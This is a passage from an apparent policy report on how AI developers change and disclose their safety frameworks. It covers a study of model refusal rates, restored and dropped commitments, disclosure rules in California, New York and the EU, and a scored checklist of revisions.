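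The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model, which was prompted in English and Chinese. Each round took about ten days, so rounds ran every two weeks over the summer of 2025. The articles also went through OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model would refuse less. DeepSeek's overall rate was around 2.6%, but it refused about 31% of articles on topics sensitive in China.

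The system also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, though this was only two articles. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30% shortly afterwards.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a jump like this might be chance. Dai and colleagues checked by repeating four of the prompts 100 times each, mainly to investigate GPT-4.1:

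- The model explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to comply in less direct ways the other 12.
- It refused "History of abortion" every time.
- It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds.
- It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article that served as a control.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing articles on abortion in September, and that the refusals were not random. They are weaker evidence of a change, because the researchers had not run the same 100 repetitions in August. At a refusal rate of 75%, an article would get through one round in four, so a single earlier success is little evidence that refusals used to be less common. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals had "likely" increased. They noted that Texas was debating a law on abortion medication that week, but said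 they could only speculate about the cause. A technical update could have had the same effect as a deliberate change of policy.

Checking more thoroughly would cost far more than saving a policy page every day. The researchers estimated that running the tests weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. Enough repetitions to measure the uncertainty could multiply this by a hundred, to more than a million dollars for following three models on one kind of request. The researchers also had to write an almost completely new list of refusal phrases when OpenAI moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, because GPT-5 declined requests in different words.

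This kind of test could be useful for checking promises about what a model will refuse to do, such as help with weapons. But most other promises in a safety framework concern the company's own conduct, and the test is of little use for those. Prompting a model cannot show whether OpenAI arranged an outside audit, or whether Anthropic's board approved a change before it took effect.

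## Whether criticism has led developers to reverse changes

Developers have rarely restored a deleted promise after a tracker or journalist noticed the deletion. In 2025 Anthropic restored a reference to some older promises on its website, which required little of the company. No developer appears to have put a dropped commitment back into its safety framework because of criticism. OpenAI made a more substantial reversal in 2024, but it concerned the company's contracts with departing employees.

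### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included letting outsiders look for dangers in their models, protecting model weights, developing ways to mark AI-generated content and researching harms such as bias. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for eight companies that joined that September, says signatories intend the promises to last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises stayed in place when the government later rescinded its executive order on AI, but that nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

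Anthropic launched a web page in November 2024 to report on these and other pledges. According to *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024), the page covered 72 promises, and the company's policy chief presented it as a way to "walk the walk when you talk the talk".

In early March 2025, The Midas Project reported on X that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's page. Anthropic had renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub", according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had deleted the commitments the week before, apparently without notice. A separate White House pledge about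 AI-generated sexual abuse images remained on the page. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, so the deletion could easily have looked political.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in The Midas Project's thread that the edit "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was "working on a fix". People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but Clark doesn't say so in the words it quoted. Anthropic also told TechCrunch that it remained committed to the promises and would "add a section directly citing where our progress aligns".

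Anthropic had put the commitments back by 28 August 2025. An archived version of the page, last updated that day, ends with a list of pledges that includes "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI".

Anthropic probably restored the commitments earlier. Another archived copy from the company has the same entry and the new title. It is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which launched in February 2025, so Anthropic evidently edited the page without changing the date. The date therefore doesn't show when the commitments returned. If this copy is the archive for the first half of 2025, as seems likely, they were back by the end of June.

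Anthropic does not seem to have fully delivered the section it promised. Most parts of the page end with a "Related Commitments" line listing the pledges that the work is meant to fulfil. In both 2025 copies, none of these lines includes the 2023 White House commitments. For example, outside testing of models is part of the first of those commitments, but the passage on it cites only an international code of conduct and two sets of promises from Seoul. Anthropic does cite the White House pledge on sexual abuse images in the relevant section, so it had no general rule against citing White House pledges. A reader could learn from the restored entry that the 2023 commitments still applied, but not how Anthropic was meeting them.

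Anthropic updated the page again on 23 July 2026. The "Related Commitments" lines now include newer pledges, such as one from the Trusted Tech Alliance, but still omit the 2023 commitments. The 2025 copies did not name them in those lines either, so their absence is not evidence of a second deletion. It is unclear whether the full list at the bottom of the page still includes the 2023 commitments. The page links to archives for each half-year since January 2025. The 2025 copies still contain the reference, but the archive for the first half of 2026 has the previous archive's caption, so it may not be a separate file.

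Half-yearly archives would miss an episode like this. Anthropic probably deleted and restored the commitments within the same six months, and a single copy from that period can't show both changes. Readers would know about them only from The Midas Project's posts and the press reports.

Whether Anthropic still lists the commitments may matter more now than it did in 2025. The Midas Project pointed out then that they had no time limit and did not depend on who was president. They did have an expiry condition, however, and California and the European Union have since begun to regulate some of the same issues. Anthropic could reasonably argue that some of the commitments have lapsed, but it would need to say so, because a missing entry could also mean that it had changed its mind.

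### Four outcomes of criticism

Anthropic's response to The Midas Project is unusual. The table sets it beside other cases and divides the outcomes into four kinds.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text restored | Puts back the earlier text or commitment | Anthropic's reference to the 2023 White House commitments |
| Text clarified | Rewords a disputed passage without returning what it removed | Anthropic's answers to readers' questions in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) |
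| Change defended but kept | Explains or justifies the new text | Anthropic's dropped promises to define ASL-4 first and to pause; OpenAI's ban on military use; Google's pledge on weapons |
| No response | Makes no public reply to the criticism | The changes missing from OpenAI's April 2025 changelog; the word "safely" in its tax filings |

Readers can easily mistake a clarification for a reversal. For example, version 3.1 of the RSP included new wording on pausing but did not restore the promise to pause.

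The campaign over that promise is probably the most important case of criticism failing to reverse a change. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and many people who had relied on it criticized the decision, including the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter covered the change in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*. Anthropic defended its decision. It voluntarily paused releases of new models that November but did not restore the promise, which is still absent from the current version of its framework.

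Broader publicity has not led developers to reverse more changes. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". No large developer seems to have restored a pledge in the five months since.

The Midas Project was less successful with OpenAI than with Anthropic. When the group challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI stood by its reading of the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI pointed to a statement in the model's safety report that was meant to clarify the ambiguous wording. The ambiguous sentence stayed in the framework, so readers have to consult that model's report to learn how OpenAI interprets a rule that applies to all its models.

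### How to tell whether criticism was the cause

A developer that changes its framework after criticism may have been planning to do so anyway. There is a good case that the criticism caused the change if it came before the decision, the developer mentions it when explaining the change, and no other cause is about as likely.

OpenAI published its clarification with GPT-5.3-Codex, before The Midas Project complained about the release, so the complaint can't have caused the clarification.

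The evidence is much stronger for Anthropic's restoration of its commitments. After The Midas Project's report, the company promised a fix and referred to the confusion the edit had caused. Anthropic might eventually have noticed an accidental deletion by itself, but it hadn't done so in the week before the report. A deliberate attempt to please the Trump administration seems less likely, because Anthropic would have had the same reason to leave the commitments off in March. Criticism therefore probably caused the restoration, or at least made it happen sooner.

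The clarifications in version 3.1 of the RSP also pass this test, since Anthropic credited readers' questions for them. OpenAI's later approval rule for national security work fails it because OpenAI did not mention its critics, the rule came as much as 21 months later, and the company's growing business with the Pentagon gave it another reason to write clearer rules. The rule did address some of the criticism of the January 2024 wording.

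Criticism may also lead a developer to loosen a rule. Google DeepMind narrowed its rule on reassessing updated models two months after The Midas Project asked whether it was following that rule. There is no direct evidence that the question prompted the change, but a developer accused of breaking a rule can end the dispute by changing the rule as well as by following it.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

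OpenAI's best-known reversal concerned the exit agreements that employees signed. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. For many, this equity was most of their pay. Those who signed also could not disclose that the agreements existed, so former employees who had worked on safety could not explain their silence.

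Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard paperwork.

This reversal mostly passes the test too. The report came before the apology, and Altman was responding to it. However, he also wrote that staff had already been revising the exit papers for about a month, so OpenAI might have changed the terms for future leavers anyway. Those revisions don't explain as well why it released people who had already signed.

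OpenAI gave up more here than Anthropic did by restoring an entry in a list, because former OpenAI employees could now criticise the company without risking their equity. But keeping the agreements would also have hurt OpenAI. Current employees held the same kind of equity and could expect to be asked to sign the same agreements one day, and recruits might have gone elsewhere. Few critics of a safety framework have as much influence as those employees and recruits. If OpenAI drops a promise of outside audits, the people who object are usually not employees who could quit or customers who could cancel a contract.

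Anthropic's retreat over Claude Fable 5 fits this explanation. The company had quietly limited what the model would do for researchers who were using it to build competing models. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported on 11 June that Anthropic was withdrawing the policy. The policy affected users of a new product, whose goodwill Anthropic presumably wanted. Because it was a restriction on customers and not a safety promise to the public, its withdrawal is only indirect evidence of how the company would treat such a promise.

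### Cost, and drafts that nobody sees

Developers may restore only what takes little effort to restore. Anthropic maintained that it was already following the White House commitments, and no one was monitoring them, so listing them again required almost nothing of the company. Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, and only 17% for the commitment to protect model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a company could remain a signatory without providing much evidence that it was following the commitments.

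Restoring the promise to pause could delay a model by months while competitors kept developing theirs. Restoring OpenAI's promise of independent audits would mean finding auditors, giving them access and accepting the consequences of their findings. Promises may also become harder to restore over time. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives developers a reason to loosen their commitments further.

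This explanation fits the known cases, but there are few of them, and critics choose which changes to contest. They are more likely to campaign over a dropped promise to pause than over a reworded sentence about paperwork. The failures may therefore look more uniform than they would in a complete list of changes.

Criticism may also influence a developer before it publishes a change. Someone at the company might warn that a proposed deletion will cause an outcry, and the company might then soften or abandon the deletion. Outsiders would see only the final text, so a count of reversals would miss this influence.

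In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak offered a rare look at this stage, although the document was proposed legislation and not a safety framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would have let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court.

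Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Four days after the leak, Anthropic had responded to outside criticism by promising lawmakers that it would rewrite the passage on overriding state AI laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The episode partly supports both explanations. It suggests that Anthropic revises drafts when people object, and most of that process normally happens out of public view. But the company had already shown this draft to lawmakers, so it had either failed to foresee the objections or foreseen them and gone ahead anyway. The concession was also limited, since the passage Anthropic agreed to rewrite addressed neither of the journalist Shakeel Hashim's two main complaints. According to Stanciuc, these were that the bill set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it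 made dangerous models much harder to block.

The evidence better supports the explanation that developers decide whether to reverse a published change based on how much they would lose by reversing it. Expected criticism probably also affects what they publish, but the effect can't have been very strong in the most serious cases. Anthropic must have expected people to object when it dropped its promise to pause, and it went ahead. It may still have rejected an even weaker version first, but outsiders would need to see earlier drafts to find out, and developers rarely publish those.

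## What counts as adequate disclosure of a change

California and the European Union now have rules on how AI developers must disclose changes to their safety frameworks, and New York's take effect in January 2027. All three require developers to give reasons for a change, but none requires them to provide a redline or let the public read the change before it takes effect. The rules apply most clearly to separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with them, so they may not cover the companies' better-known voluntary frameworks.

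### What the law requires

The EU's rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the final text on an unofficial website. California's SB 53 rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

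| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Any update of the framework | A "material modification" | A "material modification" |
| What the developer must disclose | A changelog on how and why the framework changed, a version number and the date | The modified framework and a justification | The modified framework and a justification |
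| To whom | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
| By when | Within five business days of internal approval | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

The EU Code requires the most information. Its changelog must describe "how and why the Framework has been updated", and the rule covers any update, so a company can't avoid it by calling a change minor. But the public may never see the changelog. Signatories give the AI Office the unredacted text but have to publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't specify whether the summary has to include the changelog.

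At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether they have followed their frameworks, and the assessment must list any failures to do so and the reasons for them. Anthropic voluntarily published a list like this in October 2024. The Code's rule on these assessments doesn't require signatories to publish them. Its rule on updates doesn't require them to keep old frameworks either, although another chapter requires them to keep old versions of their technical model documentation for ten years.

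California's rule is better for the public because the developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" both the new text and the justification. However, the law doesn't require a list of changes or set a standard for the justification. A developer that made ten changes could publish a paragraph about the one it considered material, and a reader without the old version would not know about the other nine.

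The law also lets developers leave a framework unchanged. It requires them to review the framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate". *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead describes a duty to update the framework at least once a year.

New York copied the disclosure rule almost word for word. If a large developer fails to publish a required document, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the act. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

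### What "material" leaves open

Neither section 22757.12 nor New York's list of definitions explains what makes a modification material, so the developer makes the first judgement. Anthropic's security footnote of May 2025 shows how much discretion this leaves. The change was immaterial if judged by its effect on risk, as Anthropic saw it, but material if judged by whether the company met its own standard, which was Ryan Greenblatt's concern.

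A workable test would be whether the new text changes what the framework allows or prohibits. The security footnote and Google DeepMind's extra condition for reassessing updated models would meet this test, but a repaired link would not. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to write rules and could presumably adopt a definition based on this test.

The deadlines matter as much as the definition. Suppose a company's board approves a material change on Monday 1 June 2026, with immediate effect. If the company has signed the EU Code, it must give the AI Office the new text by 8 June. Californians may have to wait until 1 July, if the 30 days run from the approval. If the company released a model in the meantime, California would require it to publish summaries of its risk assessments at the release. Those might alert a careful reader to the change, but the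 new text could still be unpublished.

### Anthropic's promise to publish and log changes

Anthropic's promise used to be stricter on timing than any of these laws. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". It kept the sentence unchanged in version 2.1, and the promise was still in force under version 2.2.

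Since version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic has allowed itself to publish a new text on the day it takes effect. It still promises to record "the differences from the prior draft", but no changelog entry mentions the new timing. When Anthropic wrote version 3.0, its promise was to record *any* differences. The two-sentence entry for that version records none, and the post it links to doesn't mention the timing either. On a literal reading, Anthropic broke its promise to log changes in the same revision that weakened its promise of notice.

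Nobody can sensibly log every difference in a complete rewrite, but a change to the disclosure promise itself belongs in any log.

Anthropic promises to keep the current version of the RSP on its website. It has kept all the past versions too, but hasn't promised to. For its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by contrast, it promises to "keep past Roadmaps available". In versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the RSP, Anthropic also aimed to clarify any unintended ambiguity "in the next policy update". Version 3.4 leaves interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer and doesn't repeat that aim, so the company could decide what a disputed rule means without telling anyone outside.

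Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. It would be worth explicitly asking the reviewer to compare each changelog entry with the old and new texts, which could be done in a day or so.

### Two documents at each company

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says this framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, and describes the RSP as a voluntary statement of "what we believe best practices should be". OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, with its Frontier Governance Framework covering SB 53 and the EU Code.

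The companies have reasonable grounds for this. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on the risks it considers most important, and it uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the law. In the RSP, the term refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while New York's act sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A single document would have to use the term in both senses.

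Legal exposure is probably another motive, though neither company mentions it. New York can penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so breaking any promise in the legal document could lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer would put few promises there. If the companies had to use one document for both purposes, they might cut the voluntary promises rather than accept the extra risk.

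The arrangement greatly affects which changes a developer must justify. SB 53 requires a justification when a developer materially modifies "its frontier AI framework", meaning the framework it publishes under the act. For Anthropic, this is most naturally the Frontier Compliance Framework. In February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, it therefore probably had no duty under California law to justify the change, although it did publish reasons. For OpenAI, a change to the Preparedness Framework would trigger the duty only if it led to a material change in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI might therefore have to justify rewriting its thresholds but not withdrawing a purely voluntary promise of outside audits.

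The opposite reading is also defensible. The New York act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. But the act also refers to "a" framework for each developer, and a company that has clearly labelled one document as its legal framework has the simpler argument that only that document counts. The statutory text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

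A different clause may apply more directly to the voluntary documents. California prohibits developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and New York has the same rule. Neither state limits the rule to the framework that the law requires. A changelog for a voluntary policy might therefore break the law if it described the withdrawal of an important safeguard as a clarification. The rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so careless omissions would often not violate it, and it helps only if someone notices the change.

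### The Midas Project's criticism

Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, calls the result a "dual-track system" of detailed but non-binding promises alongside vague binding ones. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's own summary describes a tiered system and an "approach to mitigations", which is compatible with her complaint, since a company can explain its approach without committing to particular measures.

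Gallagher objects more broadly that the laws put "no barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient". This is true, and disclosure rules alone can't create one. A developer that publishes an honest justification on day 30 has complied, however bad its reasons are. She also argues that a $1 million fine is too small to deter a company such as OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when she wrote. She prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert body independent of the companies writes the standards.

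A smaller fix might improve disclosure a lot. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A developer could mark its own framework the same way and publish one changelog for the whole document. If it keeps two documents, each changelog could state whether a change in one affects the other. Readers would then know when a developer had moved a promise out of the document that the law covers.

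### Justifications published so far

The state rule is new, and the division into two documents makes it hard to tell which published explanations a developer meant as legal justifications. Anthropic's reasons for versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy are useful comparisons, but the company treats that policy as voluntary.

Meta's April 2026 revision is a better test if Meta uses its Advanced AI Scaling Framework to comply with SB 53. Removing the words "stop development" was surely a material change. The law requires a justification "for that modification", and Meta's general reasons for revising the framework would be a weak one at best because they don't explain the deletion.

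xAI's case is more straightforward because the company stated in December 2025 that its framework complied with California's law. It revised that document on 30 June 2026. If the revision was material, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July, and it does not appear to have published one. It might answer that adding terms from the EU Code changed nothing important. Without a list of changes, readers would have to compare the two files themselves to judge that answer.

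### A short checklist

The laws, Anthropic's promises and critics' proposals together suggest seven things that a developer should do when it revises a safety framework:

1. Keep the old version online, with its dates, where readers can easily find it.
2. Publish a redline against the previous version. For a complete rewrite, add a table showing what became of each old commitment.
3. List every change that affects what the developer must do, may do or must publish.
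4. State plainly which changes loosen a commitment, with the old and new rules side by side.
5. Give the reason for each of these changes, including the reason for its timing if a model is about to depend on it.
6. Name the person or body that approved the revision, and the date.
7. Publish any loosening at least a month before it takes effect.

The EU Code already requires developers to explain how and why a framework changed, though possibly only to the AI Office. California and New York require developers to publish their reasons for material changes. Anthropic's earlier promise is a precedent for advance notice, and the one-month period comes from the dispute over its security footnote. No law requires developers to identify which changes loosen their frameworks, but almost every critic of these revisions has complained about a loosening that the developer didn't identify.

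Naming the approver is useful even when a policy already sets out who must approve changes, as Anthropic's does, because a general rule doesn't confirm that the process took place or show whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust objected. The changelog could state both in one sentence.

The first and fourth items matter most. If the old text is available, outsiders can make their own redline and find most of the omissions. If the developer also lists every change that loosens the framework, outsiders know where to look. A company that did only these two things would be more open than one that published a polished redline of a rewrite with no explanation.

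Developers should apply the same checklist when they change how they interpret a rule. OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment requirement and xAI's exception for coding models both affected what each company could release, and neither required an edit to the company's framework. A developer that adopts a new reading should put it in the framework and log it, as Anthropic once aimed to do with ambiguities.

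### Cost, secrecy and honest revision

Most of this disclosure takes little work. Software can produce a redline in seconds, and a board that approves a revision presumably already receives a list of the changes. The state laws exempt smaller companies. Advance notice is a greater burden because it could delay a release, and Anthropic revised the RSP five times between February and July 2026, though it could have grouped some of those revisions. Notice is unnecessary when a developer tightens a rule, and a developer facing a real emergency could act at once and explain why it didn't wait.

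Security is a weak objection to publishing a redline, since an attacker could find the same changes by comparing the two public documents. The reasons for a change can be sensitive, however. If a company excluded some employees from a security standard because it had no way to stop them, publishing that would help a thief. California and New York already have a sensible rule for this. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A changelog could follow the same rule, with the full reasons going to the board and an outside reviewer.

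The worry that scrutiny makes developers less honest is harder to answer. A company that expects bad headlines whenever it admits to loosening a rule might keep the rule but stop following it, or promise very little from the start. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the old RSP put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to find that its models fell short of the thresholds. Pressure to keep a framework's text unchanged could similarly lead staff to change how they interpret it instead.

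This risk is real, but staying silent hasn't protected the companies. The Intercept, Obsolete, Greenblatt and Steven Adler all used the word "quietly" in their criticism, so how the companies made the changes became part of the complaint. A developer that announces when it loosens its framework can at least avoid that part of the criticism. Critics can help by judging the decision separately from its disclosure, as Greenblatt and Adler did.

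Another objection, which Gallagher attributes to the policy writer Dean Ball, is that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. That may well be right, but it doesn't count against this checklist, because the checklist leaves the content of the framework entirely to the developer.

### The cases scored

In the table, "No" means there is no public sign that the developer took that step. "Rule only" means the policy names who must approve changes, but the published notice doesn't confirm who approved this one. The scores cover only disclosure, not whether a revision was wise.

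| Revision | Old text kept | Redline | All changes listed | Loosenings named | Reasons | Approver | Month's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Rule only | No |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.1 (March 2025) | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Rule only | No |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rule only | No |
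| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 (February 2026) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Rule only | No |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Rule only | No |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Rule only | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 to 3.1 (2025–26) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
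| Meta, second framework (April 2026) | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| xAI, latest revision (June 2026) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, usage policies (January 2024) | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Google, AI Principles (February 2025) | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic, list of White House commitments (March 2025) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
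| OpenAI, mission in its tax filing (November 2025) | Yes, by law | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, usage policies (October 2026) | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Anthropic gets "Partly" for naming the loosening in versions 2.2 and 3.0 because it called the 2.2 revision minor and its 3.0 announcement was less clear than the policy itself.

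OpenAI's latest update to its usage policies is the only revision that came with a month's notice. Those policies bind customers, who need time to adjust their products, but OpenAI could give readers the same notice of changes to its Preparedness Framework.
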